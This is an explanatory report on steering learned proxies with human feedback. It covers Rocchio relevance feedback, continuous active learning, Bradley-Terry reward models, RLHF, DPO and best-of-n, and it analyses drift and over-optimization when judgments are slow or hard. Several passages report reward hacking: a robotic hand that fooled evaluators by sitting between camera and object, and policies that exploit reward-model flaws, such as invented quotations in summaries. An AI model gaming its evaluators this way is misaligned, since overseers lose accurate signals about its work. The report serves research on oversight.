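# Steering learned proxies with human feedback when judgments are slow or hard

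## What it means to steer a learned proxy with human judgments

Search engines, recommenders and many AI systems choose their outputs by a score. The score stands in for something that people want but can't write down as a formula, such as a useful search result or a sound answer. Engineers therefore ask people to judge a sample of outputs, then fit a model to the judgments. That model is a learned proxy, which scores outputs in place of a person and does so quickly enough to cover millions of them. To steer the system, people supply more judgments, hoping to bring the proxy and the outputs chosen with it closer to what they want.

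Relevance feedback and preference learning are two families of methods that work this way. In relevance feedback, which comes from search, a person marks some results as relevant and others as not, and the engine adjusts the search accordingly, for instance with the Rocchio formula. In preference learning, people choose between outputs and engineers fit a model to the choices, often a reward model, which gives each output a number. Training an AI system to earn high numbers from a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) called it the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

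Most judgments that such systems collect in bulk are quick. This report covers whether quick judgments are good enough to steer by, and what happens when nobody can judge the outputs quickly or accurately.

### From the goal to the output, and round again

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) separates fast judgments, which take roughly 30 seconds or less and come easily to most people, from slow ones, which may need long reasoning, research or discussion. Its example is a student looking for video lectures for a thesis on recent Chinese history. An inaudible lecture is poor by both kinds of judgment. A fluent lecture full of errors looks useful at first, and it may take five hours of fact-checking to find out that it isn't.

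The intended goal in this example is a list of lectures that the student would still call useful after judging them with enough time, knowledge and information. Students actually give a click, a Like or a rating after half a minute. An engineer fits a model to those ratings to predict a rating for every lecture in the catalog, including those that no student has opened. This model is the learned proxy. The recommender then shows the ten lectures with the highest predicted ratings, and this list is the optimized output.

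Part of the goal can be lost at each step. Casper and colleagues model feedback as a function of the person, the output and random noise, and warn that reality departs from this framework in several ways. Random noise would do little harm to the lecture ratings, since a thousand careless ratings roughly average out, but a confident lecturer who is wrong shifts all thousand in the same direction.

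The form of the feedback matters too. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, defines feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a response, such as a yes or no, or a written critique. Simpler formats are easier to collect but carry less information. A Like does not record whether the student liked the argument or the camera work, so a proxy fitted to Likes may track either. Casper and colleagues point out that many different models can fit the same judgments, even with correct labels and unlimited data. Picking the highest-scoring lectures makes the problem worse, because it also selects those the proxy overrates most.

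In practice, engineers repeat these steps in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the process for language models. In each round, the current policy, which is the model the engineers are optimizing, writes two responses to each prompt, and a judge marks the better one. The engineers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, alone or together with the old ones, and then optimize the policy against it. For the lecture recommender, students rate the lectures on the last list, the engineer refits the proxy, and the recommender produces a new list.

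Engineers have to tune how long they optimize the policy before refitting the proxy. Refitting too often wastes information in the labels they already have, while waiting too long lets the policy move into regions where the proxy is unreliable. In one set of experiments in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) checked the policy every 50 training steps against 100 fresh expert judgments and refit the proxy once the expert's score had fallen by about a standard deviation. Their expert was a stronger language model standing in for a person. They checked this often because they found the damage from waiting too long difficult to reverse.

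### Too slow, too hard, or out of sight

The intended goal is defined by the judgments people would make with enough time, knowledge and information. Real judgments can lack any of these, and supplying one does little to make up for a lack of the others.

Even if a five-hour fact-check reaches the right verdict, checking every lecture this way could take too much human time. A million lectures would take five million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year. A million 30-second ratings would take a little over 8,000 hours, or about four people working for a year. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather Than Qualitative Problem*, argues that this is also the more central case for AI systems. People could eventually assess any single action, but the system takes so many that each one gets only a small budget of human time. Shlegeris also distinguishes getting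 too few judgments for the money from getting them too late. For example, an accurate fact-check doesn't help a student who has already handed in the thesis.

When slow judgments are accurate, it makes sense to get more information from each one and to use fast judgments wherever they predict the slow verdict. On a research-plan writing task, Ye and Benton fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's full written assessments and matched the result of training directly on expert scores, using a tenth as many expert judgments. On a story-writing task, they also fitted a proxy to the expert's numerical scores alone, and training against it went wrong within 200 steps in every round. This fits the point that simple formats carry less information, though Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

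Suppose the student who checks the lecture reads no Chinese, and the lecture rests on a mistranslated document. The student may reach the same wrong verdict after fifty hours as after five. This is a hard judgment, meaning that the evaluator (whoever judges the output) often gets it wrong no matter how much time they have. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit checked model-written summaries and missed over half of the critical errors.

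Paying for more hours or hiring more students would help little here, since ten students who can't read Chinese will mostly agree with one another. The evaluator needs help, perhaps from a translator or a tool that points to the doubtful passage. To test whether the help works, an experimenter needs cases where somebody knows the answer. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes using tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the general AI systems of the time fail, so that the specialists' answers can be used to check the results.

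Finally, suppose the errors come in the second half of the lecture, but the evaluators see only a ten-minute clip from the first half. A historian of China with a free week would do no better than the student. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used RLHF to train a robotic hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional scene, while the evaluators saw flat images of it. The trained hand moved between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object, because the evaluators could not tell the difference. More ratings of the same images would not have corrected this, since the images did not show the difference between a grasp and a near miss. A second camera might have corrected it, and the lecture's evaluators similarly need the whole recording.

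These cases overlap. An evaluator in a hurry overlooks things that are on the screen, which Casper and colleagues count as another form of not seeing. Shlegeris grants that when an action is so subtle that checking it would cost more than the project's whole budget, there is no practical difference between "too expensive to judge" and "impossible to judge". The diagnosis still matters, because paying for longer fact-checks doesn't help a company when the real problem is the ten-minute clip.

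### Proxy drift and over-optimization

A proxy may agree well with the intended goal at first, but as feedback and optimization continue, a gap may grow between what the proxy scores highly and what serves the goal. This growing gap is proxy drift. Query drift is a closely related problem in search, where a revised query moves away from the user's need because unsuitable results were counted as relevant.

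Mistaken judgments can cause drift by changing the proxy itself. If students give high ratings to fluent lectures that are wrong, the proxy puts more weight on fluency when the engineer refits it. The next list then holds more fluent lectures, so the next batch of ratings is mostly about those. Casper and colleagues describe how this kind of error builds up when engineers gather feedback on the policy's own outputs, because the data fill with features that the reward model overrates and lose the ones it underrates. Here, dry, accurate lectures drop off the list, so students never give them the ratings that could bring them back.

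Drift can also happen when every judgment is correct. For example, if all the rated lectures come from university departments, where lectures that show many sources on screen tend to be good, the proxy may learn to give extra points for sources on screen. Optimization over the whole catalog can then lead to a channel that displays invented citations, unlike anything students have rated. Wolf and colleagues explain more generally that optimization changes what the policy produces, so the reward model ends up scoring outputs unlike those it was fitted to. Because training rewards high scores, the policy tends to end up producing the kinds of outputs on which the reward model is least reliable.

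Fresh judgments affect these two causes differently. Accurate judgments correct the proxy where it had never been corrected, while mistaken ones add to its errors. Wolf and colleagues tested only the favorable case. They used one large reward model as both the judge and the measure of truth, so no judgment could be wrong. Over four rounds of refitting, the gap between proxy and judge narrowed, though the gains shrank after the third round and a little over-optimization persisted. Their experiments don't show what refitting does when judges err.

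Over-optimization is narrower than drift. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the word for optimizing so hard against a learned model that the true objective suffers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it more strictly as the regime in which raising the proxy's score lowers true quality.

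A simple case from Gao and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Let the proxy's score be the true score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises the expected true score by a fixed share of the increase:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, the share is one half, so lectures that the proxy scores ten points above average are really five points better on average, and those it scores twenty points above are ten better. The gap between proxy score and true quality keeps growing, but the lectures keep improving, so this is drift without over-optimization. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the true score first rose and then fell, so the errors of their reward models cannot all have been this mild. Where the fall begins depends partly on how much human feedback the proxy has received. In the model that Aouad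 and colleagues analyze, the amount of optimization that a set of comparisons can support grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

### Putting the question to a test

All this can be reduced to measuring whether the proxy ranks outputs in the same order as slow judgments do, and whether it still does after optimization.

To run the test on the lectures, checkers could draw 100 at random, fact-check each for five hours, and count how often the proxy puts a pair of lectures in the same order as they do. After optimization, they would draw 100 lectures from the new lists and repeat the count. The two rounds would take 1,000 hours. The test may need to be bigger, since Ye and Benton needed on the order of a thousand samples to measure this kind of agreement cleanly. With that many lectures in each round, the test would take about 10,000 hours, which is still 0.2% of the time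 needed for slow judgments on a million lectures.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a high score from the reward model is not enough, and engineers should also test the finished system against human judgments held out from training. Those judgments have to be made slowly, because if they are 30-second ratings, the fluent but mistaken lecture will pass again. Casper and colleagues likewise complain that reward models are usually evaluated with the same signal that trained them, human approval, so the evaluation and the reward model tend to fail in the same places.

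Besides agreement in ranking, the test should record whether the average slow judgment of the chosen lectures went up or down. Ye and Benton tracked the correlation between proxy and expert scores during training and saw it fall as optimization went on. In some later rounds, the correlation was still positive while the expert's score for the outputs was already dropping. Measured agreement can also fall simply because lectures from the top of a list differ less from one another than lectures drawn at random.

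Few studies can run all of this. Mathematical results assume some pattern of error and derive its consequences, but evidence that people err in that pattern has to come from elsewhere. Simulated judges let researchers track the true score through every stage of optimization. Gao and colleagues used one because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted. Their large "gold" reward model supplied 100,000 comparisons and also served as the ground truth. This kind of setup allows close measurement of the damage from optimization, but it includes human error only if the experimenter adds it.

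Timed studies measure how far people's fast and slow verdicts differ, which the simulations have to assume, but these studies need not involve any optimization. Experiments that train models on people's own judgments combine human judgments with optimization, but they incur the expense that Gao and colleagues were trying to avoid. Where judgments are hard, experiments can measure whether aids make evaluators more accurate, but only if somebody already knows the right answers. Deployed systems offer real users and real optimization on a scale that no laboratory can match, but the clicks and Likes in their logs are mostly fast judgments.

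## Relevance feedback: how marked results change a search

Relevance feedback is the older of the two families. Its classic form uses only averages and addition, so a reader can work out by hand how one wrong judgment changes a search.

### Pages and queries as lists of weights

A search engine can describe a page by a vector, a list of numbers with one for each term in the engine's vocabulary. Each number is the term's weight on that page, or zero if the page lacks the term. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, used weights between 0 and 1 that are higher when a page repeats a term and lower when many pages in the collection contain it. The engine turns the query into a vector in the same way, then scores each page by multiplying the query's weight for each term by the page's weight for that term and adding the products.

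In a simple example, a search engine's vocabulary has three terms, in the order jaguar, car, cat. A user who wants to read about the animal types "jaguar", which gives the query (1, 0, 0). The engine returns two pages about the animal, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0.6), and one about the carmaker, (1, 1, 0). All three score 1, so the scores don't rank the animal pages above the carmaker page.

Salton and Buckley recommend treating this first search as a trial run. Most people don't know the collection well enough to write a good query, but they can look at a few results and mark the useful ones.

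### Rocchio's rule

Joseph Rocchio developed the standard way of using those marks for SMART, an experimental retrieval system that Gerard Salton ran in the 1960s. Harman, in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques*, dates the first published experiments to 1965. The rule is:

new query = a × (old query) + b × (mean of the relevant pages) − c × (mean of the non-relevant pages)

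The numbers a, b and c set how much the engine trusts the old query, the relevant pages and the non-relevant pages. Let a = 1, b = 0.75 and c = 0.15, and suppose the user marks all three pages correctly. The mean of the two animal pages is (1, 0, 0.8), so the new query is:

(1, 0, 0) + 0.75 × (1, 0, 0.8) − 0.15 × (1, 1, 0) = (1.6, −0.15, 0.6)

Engines usually set negative weights to zero, which leaves (1.6, 0, 0.6). The animal pages now score 2.2 and 1.96, and the carmaker page scores 1.6. The query also now includes "cat", which the user never typed, so the engine can find pages that contain "cat" but not "jaguar".

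The rule approximates an ideal query. If someone had correctly marked every page in the collection, the engine could subtract the mean vector of the non-relevant pages from the mean vector of the relevant ones. Among query vectors of equal length, the one pointing in that direction gives the largest difference between the two groups' average scores. Nobody has those marks before the search, so the rule uses the few pages the user has judged and keeps some of the old query. The result is a small learned proxy, fitted to perhaps a dozen judgments.

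In the example, subtracting the carmaker page also lowered the weight of "jaguar", a term the user does want, by 0.15. Non-relevant pages often share terms with relevant ones, which is a reason to keep c small. Salton and Buckley got better results with b = 0.75 and c = 0.25 than with equal weights or with c = 0. The best of the 12 methods they tried was a variant by Eleanor Ide that adds up the relevant vectors without averaging them and subtracts only the highest-ranked non-relevant one.

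Salton and Buckley tested these methods on six collections of 1,033 to 12,684 documents, using marks on the top 15 results of each search. On five of the collections, one round of Ide's method raised precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) by 87% on average, and Rocchio's rule raised it by 70%. With Ide's method, the gain was 160% on a collection with queries of about nine terms and 47% on one with queries of about 28. They suggest that feedback helps short queries more because short queries leave more out.

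Before comparing the two searches, the researchers removed the documents the user had already seen. Harman explains that if those documents count, a second search nearly always looks spectacular, because the marked documents simply move up the list. Even with them removed, the measured gains depend on the marks being sound. The researchers took the marks from relevance judgments supplied with the test collections, and used the same judgments to decide whether the second search was better. Other researchers have since deliberately varied the quality of the marks.

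### How a wrong mark causes drift

A user in a hurry might see "Jaguar" in the carmaker page's title and mark the page relevant without opening it. Three pages are then marked relevant and none non-relevant. The mean of the three is about (1, 0.33, 0.53), and the new query is (1.75, 0.25, 0.4).

Compared with the query from correct marks, "car" rose from 0 to 0.25 and "cat" dropped from 0.6 to 0.4. Because of this query drift, the carmaker page now scores 2.00, just ahead of the second animal page at 1.99. In a larger collection, the next list would also include more pages about cars, so the error could build up as it did with the fluent lectures.

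A second round of feedback can undo most of the damage. If the user now marks the same three pages correctly, Rocchio's rule changes the query to (2.35, 0.1, 1), and both animal pages again score well above the carmaker page. The query still gives "car" a small weight because each new query builds on the last.

The same mistake also distorts methods that use a different formula. In 1976, Stephen Robertson and Karen Spärck Jones proposed weighting a term by how much more often it occurs in relevant documents than in the rest. If p is the probability that a relevant page contains the term, and u is the probability that a non-relevant page does, the weight is:

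log [ p(1 − u) / (u(1 − p)) ]

The engine scores a page by adding the weights of the query terms it contains. Salton and Buckley note that these weights are optimal if terms occur independently of one another and the engine records only whether a page contains a term, not how often.

The engine has to estimate p and u from the marks. Suppose the user has marked R pages relevant, r of which contain the term, and that n of the N pages in the collection contain it. The conventional estimates are:

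p = (r + 0.5) / (R + 1) and u = (n − r + 0.5) / (N − R + 1)

The added halves keep the formula usable when none of the marked pages contains the term.

Say the collection has 10,000 pages, of which 500 contain "cat" and 1,000 contain "car". After the user correctly marks the two animal pages, "cat" has a weight of about 4.6 and "car" about 0.6, using natural logarithms. If the user also marks the carmaker page relevant by mistake, "cat" drops to about 3.5 and "car" rises to about 1.7. Both methods treat every mark as correct, so changing the formula does not protect against a wrong mark.

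The probabilistic formula only weights terms, so the engine needs a separate way to choose new terms. Harman points out that reweighting alone can't help find relevant documents that share no terms with the query. In Salton and Buckley's tests, the probabilistic methods generally did somewhat worse than the best vector methods, even with new terms added.

### Marks, clicks and guesses

So far, the user has given explicit feedback by marking results, knowing that the engine will use the marks. Engines can also collect implicit feedback by inferring relevance from behavior such as clicks or time spent on a page. This takes no extra effort from users, but they don't intend a click as a judgment of relevance, and whether they click depends partly on where the engine placed the result.

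Pseudo-relevance feedback, also called blind feedback, uses no judgments from the user. The engine runs the query, treats its own top results as relevant, and applies a method such as Rocchio's rule to them. This can help when most of those results are relevant, since they may contain useful terms that a short query left out. But the engine's own ranking is the only evidence that they are relevant.

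Suppose that after the hurried user's mistake, the engine applies blind feedback and treats its top two pages as relevant. These are the first animal page and the carmaker page, and their mean is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Adding 0.75 times this mean to the query gives (2.5, 0.625, 0.775). The carmaker page's lead over the second animal page grows from 0.01 to 0.16 without any new mistake. If the engine repeats the step, the lead grows again.

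In *Better than the Real Thing?*, Kurland, Lee and Domshlak (2005) use the documents from one round as the queries for the next, and they warn that a few non-relevant documents early on can seriously skew everything that follows. They also point out that even if every top result is relevant, the list may cover only one aspect of what the user needs. If all the top pages about jaguars discuss zoos, blind feedback favors more pages about zoos, and a user who also wanted to know about wild jaguars may never see pages about them.

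How well blind feedback works therefore depends on the first search. Derczynski, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *A Data Driven Approach to Query Expansion in Question Answering*, studied systems that search for texts and then extract an answer from them. With one widely used search engine, the top 20 texts contained no answer for at least 35% of the questions. The researchers predicted that blind feedback would be unlikely to help overall, and their tests confirmed this. But they could improve the results for 87 of 118 difficult questions by adding search words from texts known to contain the answers, leaving out the answers themselves. Blind feedback cannot reliably pick out such texts, because it takes words from the top results whether or not they contain an answer.

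### Keeping weight on the original query

The standard defense against drift is to keep substantial weight on the original query. It is the only part of the search that the user wrote, and later mistakes can't change it. Salton and Buckley report from experience that it is better to keep the original terms in a feedback query. One of their probabilistic methods does this by treating each query term as if it had appeared in three additional relevant documents.

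Kurland and colleagues tried several ways to tie later rounds back to the original query. One of them gives each document a weighted average of two scores:

λ × (score after feedback) + (1 − λ) × (score for the original query)

The engine relies entirely on the feedback when λ = 1 and ignores it when λ = 0. Another protection keeps the best documents from the last round but ranks them by the original query. Kurland and colleagues also limited the number of rounds. Their methods, which combined these protections with groups of similar documents, improved both precision and recall (the share of all relevant documents that the search finds) over a standard search without feedback.

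However, anchoring can't resolve ambiguity in the original query. In the jaguar example, all three pages contain "jaguar" with a weight of 1, so raising a from 1 to 3 adds 2 to every score and leaves the order unchanged. The extra weight helps keep out a page about used cars that never mentions Jaguar, but it doesn't move the carmaker page down the ranking. Short queries gain the most from feedback, but they also give the engine the least information to counteract feedback that is wrong.

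Harman describes another safeguard that Rocchio used in his early experiments. A new term could enter the query only if it occurred in at least half of the relevant documents and in more relevant than non-relevant ones. In the hurried user's search, this filter would have excluded "car", which appears in only one of the three pages marked relevant, and kept "cat", which appears in two. But the filter works like a majority vote, so it catches isolated slips but not mistakes the user makes consistently.

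### Rocchio's rule with learned embeddings

Many current search systems represent texts as embeddings, which are vectors produced by a trained neural network. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, even if they have no words in common. Rocchio's rule still works, since it uses only averages and addition. However, the positions in an embedding don't usually correspond to words, so an engineer can't look at the new query and see that "car" was added.

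*RLIRank* (2021) applies a version of the rule to embeddings and multiplies the feedback in round n by γⁿ. If γ is less than 1, each round moves the query less than the one before. This limits late drift but gives the earliest marks the most influence, even when later marks are more careful. The method also treats unmarked results as non-relevant, though the user may not have looked at them.

Claydon, Connor and Dearle (2026), in *Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing*, use a form of blind feedback to speed up search. Their program finds the vectors closest to a query vector without comparing the query with everything in the collection. It searches one part of the collection, averages the closest vectors found so far, and uses that average to decide where to search next. On several large benchmark datasets, this cut both the time to build the index and the time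 to answer queries by up to 40%.

Drift is much less of a danger here than in the jaguar search because the program can quickly measure exactly how close each candidate is to the original query. A poor average may make it miss some of the closest vectors, but won't make a distant one look close. There is no equally fast and accurate way to check whether the closest vectors belong to pages the user wants.

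### Continuous active learning

Some searches have to find nearly everything relevant. Lawyers may have to hand over all the documents relevant to a case, and medical researchers reviewing a treatment want every trial of it. People can be poor at telling when they have found enough. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) recounts a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had about 20%.

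Continuous active learning applies relevance feedback to this kind of review. It replaces the revised query with a classifier, a model that predicts whether the reviewer would call a document relevant. In the version that Cormack and Grossman describe, the process runs as follows:

1. The reviewer supplies one relevant document or a description that can stand in for one.
2. The software adds 100 random documents and temporarily labels them non-relevant. Most of these labels will be right if relevant documents are rare.
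3. The software fits a classifier to all the labels and then discards the random documents.
4. The reviewer judges the documents that the classifier scores highest.
5. The software adds these judgments to its training set and returns to step 2, until the reviewer has found enough.

The first batch holds one document, and each later batch is a tenth larger than the one before, rounded up. The first ten batches therefore contain only 55 documents, and the classifier gets a correction after each batch.

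Uncertainty sampling instead shows the reviewer the documents the classifier is least certain about. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier work which found that this generally does better when relevant documents are common, while showing the documents most likely to be relevant works well when relevant documents are rare. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), they simulated a human reviewer on eight review tasks. Continuous active learning generally gave better results than methods that train a classifier first and then apply it to the whole collection.

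If a reviewer wrongly rejects an early memo, the classifier gives similar memos lower scores, and the reviewer may never see them. The rule for stopping can make this worse. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool for medical reviews that refits its classifier after every decision. The tool can stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row, so a run of wrong rejections would end the review too early. It also offers a statistical test of whether the review has reached a target, such as 99% of the relevant records, but that test relies on the same reviewer's decisions.

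Refitting on all the judgments makes mistakes easier to undo than repeatedly revising a query does. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) uses a small language model as the classifier. Each of its ten rounds adds 100 labels, returns the model to its original state and trains it on all the labels collected so far. If a reviewer corrects an old label, the mistake doesn't affect the next classifier, whereas the jaguar query kept some weight on "car".

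Reviewers can make many mistakes. Cormack and Grossman (2026) show this in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, using 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. Junior lawyers judged all of the documents, and a subject expert judged a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers had accepted.

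Cormack and Grossman then trained a form of continuous active learning on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' judgments, none of them from the expert's sample. They measured agreement as the number of documents both parties accepted divided by the number at least one accepted. The junior lawyers scored 0.322 against the expert and the classifier scored 0.361, so the classifier agreed with the expert slightly more than the junior lawyers did. The difference is small and comes from one case with 73 relevant documents, though Cormack and Grossman say it fits earlier results. A likely explanation is that scattered mistakes average out over 2,000 judgments, though a misunderstanding shared by the whole team would not.

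The expert is also an imperfect standard. In earlier work that Cormack and Grossman cite, an archivist judged the same documents at two different times, and his agreement with himself was between 0.602 and 0.806 on this measure.

The outcome also depends on whether the junior lawyers must approve the classifier's selections. If they must, recall by the expert's standard can't exceed about 64%, however good the classifier is, because they reject the rest of the documents that the expert would call relevant. When the selections stood without their approval, recall could exceed 90%, but the legal team handed over more documents that the expert would call non-relevant.

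## Preference learning: how comparisons become a reward model

Preference learning combines many people's choices into a proxy that can score outputs nobody has judged, including text a model hasn't written yet. A revised search query, by contrast, usually serves one person.

### Why people compare outputs

Suppose the students from the lecture example use a language model to summarize lectures, and its engineers want better summaries. The engineers could ask students to rate each summary from 1 to 5, but one student's 3 may be another's 4, and the ratings may not separate summaries of similar quality. *Bridging the Gap* describes reducing a complex text to a single score as a hard and ill-defined task. Asking which of two summaries is better avoids the differences in personal scales, since a strict student and a lenient one can make the same choice.

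Engineers often begin by asking people to write good summaries for the model to imitate. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that such examples are expensive and that qualities like tone or politeness rarely have one correct version to copy. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

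The summary a person chooses in a comparison may still be wrong if the other one is worse. The choice also doesn't show how much better the chosen summary is. In some early work, people marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, the researchers still kept only which option each person preferred when they trained the reward model.

### The Bradley-Terry model

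To turn choices into scores, engineers need an assumption about how people choose. Most use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a hidden reward r, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If summary A has a reward of 2 and summary B has a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and people choose A 73% of the time. With a difference of 0 they choose A half the time, and with a difference of 3 they choose it 95% of the time. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these percentages, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

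Nobody can observe the rewards, so engineers start with guesses and adjust them to make people's actual choices more probable. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if a student chooses A and 1.31 if the student chooses B. Training raises the score of the chosen summary and lowers the other score, each by:

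step size × (1 − predicted probability of the choice)

With a step size of 0.5, a choice of B, the less likely option, moves B's score from 1 to 1.37 and A's from 2 to 1.63. The predicted chance of choosing A drops from 73% to 57%. A choice of A would have moved each score by only 0.13 and raised the chance to 78%. Over many comparisons, these changes cancel out when the predicted probability matches the share of people who choose A.

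As A's lead over B grows, the effect of choosing B quickly becomes much larger than that of choosing A. With a lead of 4, a choice of B moves the scores about 55 times as far. This helps when the lead was a mistake, but a careless click on an obvious pair has the same large effect.

In practice, engineers train one network to score all outputs instead of adjusting each score separately, so one choice changes the scores of many outputs. Liu and colleagues describe the usual design, which takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains the whole network on the comparisons. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of an output's features. Each comparison adds the features of the chosen summary to the weights and subtracts those of the rejected one, in proportion to how surprising the choice was. This is close to Rocchio's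 rule, which adds relevant pages and subtracts non-relevant ones but doesn't scale them by surprise. If a student chooses a summary for its accuracy and it happens to be short, the scores of other short summaries rise too.

### RLHF step by step

RLHF uses the reward model to train the policy, which here is the language model that writes the summaries.

1. Engineers take a pretrained language model, usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and keep an unchanged copy as the starting model.
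2. The policy writes two or more summaries of each lecture.
3. People choose the better summary in each pair.
4. Engineers fit the reward model to the choices.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy in small steps so that summaries with high rewards become more likely. A penalty discourages it from moving far from the starting model.
6. The new policy writes fresh summaries, people compare them, and the process returns to step 4.

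In step 5, the algorithm tries to maximize:

average reward − τ × (average of log [policy's probability / starting model's probability])

The second average, taken over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model would write a certain summary once in 1,000 attempts and the new policy writes it once in 10, the new policy is 100 times as likely to write it. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with τ = 0.1 the penalty lowers this summary's reward by 0.46 points.

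The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / τ)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, which have rewards of 2 and 1. With τ = 1, when the best policy writes one of the two, it writes A 73% of the time. This share rises to 88% with τ = 0.5 and to over 99.99% with τ = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a small difference in reward into near certainty, even if the difference is an error in the reward model.

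Liu and colleagues explain that without a penalty, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. But the penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change, so it discourages real improvements as much as equally large changes for the worse. Engineers have to tune τ, and the value they choose can noticeably affect how the final model behaves.

### Best-of-n and direct preference optimization

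Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without changing the policy. The language model writes n summaries, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 about 2.8. The method is easy to set up, and engineers can replace the reward model without retraining the policy, but generating each final summary takes n times as much compute. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n, like reinforcement learning, can over-optimize against the reward model.

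Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

reward = τ × log (new probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant is the same for both summaries of a lecture, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Any policy therefore implies a reward difference between two summaries, and engineers can use that difference directly in the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write A and half as likely to write B. With τ = 0.5, the implied difference is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, so the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 67%. If a student chooses B, training makes B more likely and A less likely.

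DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute because the policy doesn't have to generate new samples during training, but it relies on the same assumption about how people choose. Liu and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model can be better when comparisons are scarce or that assumption fits poorly. Mistaken comparisons affect the result in both methods, through the reward model in RLHF and directly in DPO.

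### Labels collected once and labels collected during training

Engineers can collect all their comparisons before training the policy and then leave the reward model fixed. This is simpler, but people then judge only summaries from the starting model. Suppose the reward model favors quotations and the policy starts to invent them. No earlier comparison includes an invented quotation, so more training on the old labels can't correct the reward model.

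Fresh labels can correct a reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model gives a summary with invented quotations a score of 4 and a plain, accurate one a score of 1. It then predicts only a 5% chance that a student will prefer the accurate summary. If a student notices the invention and chooses the accurate summary, training on that choice moves the scores almost as far as a single comparison can. Comparisons of the current policy's outputs are useful because they often include the reward model's mistakes that the policy has learned to exploit.

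But a student who doesn't check the quotations may choose the summary that contains them. The reward model had given this choice a 95% probability, so the scores hardly change and the mistake stays. New labels also don't remove habits that people bring to every batch. Lambert lists several, including preferring longer answers, liking flattery, and judging an answer by its opening.

Engineers often collect labels in batches, using outputs from recent versions of the model. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which a company delivers comparisons every week for six weeks. Engineers expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, they may have to keep collecting comparisons of outputs from a model they don't trust. Meta's engineers collected labels for Llama 2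 in 14 stages.

### Choosing which pairs to judge

Since judgments take time and effort, engineers may want to choose the pairs that give the reward model the most information. Liu and colleagues show that under the Bradley-Terry model, the information from a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that a person chooses summary A. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0475 for a pair that people split 95 to 5, so the even pair provides about 5.3 times as much information if the summaries in each pair differ equally in their features. Two nearly identical summaries also make an even pair, but comparing them provides almost no information.

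Some methods choose a batch of pairs that together cover many features. Others choose the pairs for which the reward model's estimate of the difference is least certain. This second approach resembles uncertainty sampling in document review, and it avoids paying people to confirm what the model already predicts well.

The calculation assumes that people answer close pairs as reliably as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. But a pair may be close because one summary contains an error that is hard to find, and people may then often choose the wrong summary. If 30% of answers on even pairs are reversed at random, the information from those pairs falls to (1 − 2 × 0.3)², or 16%, of what it was. An even pair then gives slightly less information than a 95-to-5 pair without reversals. If the mistakes mostly favor the same kind of summary, the result is worse, because choosing close pairs fills the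 training data with those mistakes.

One remedy is to choose who judges each pair, as well as which pairs to judge. Liu and colleagues describe methods that estimate how reliable each person is, in some cases separately for different kinds of prompts. Engineers could then send a pair about a disputed treaty to a historian and leave questions of clarity to the students. This saves the historian's time, but it works only if the engineers can tell which pairs need a historian.

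### What response time can add

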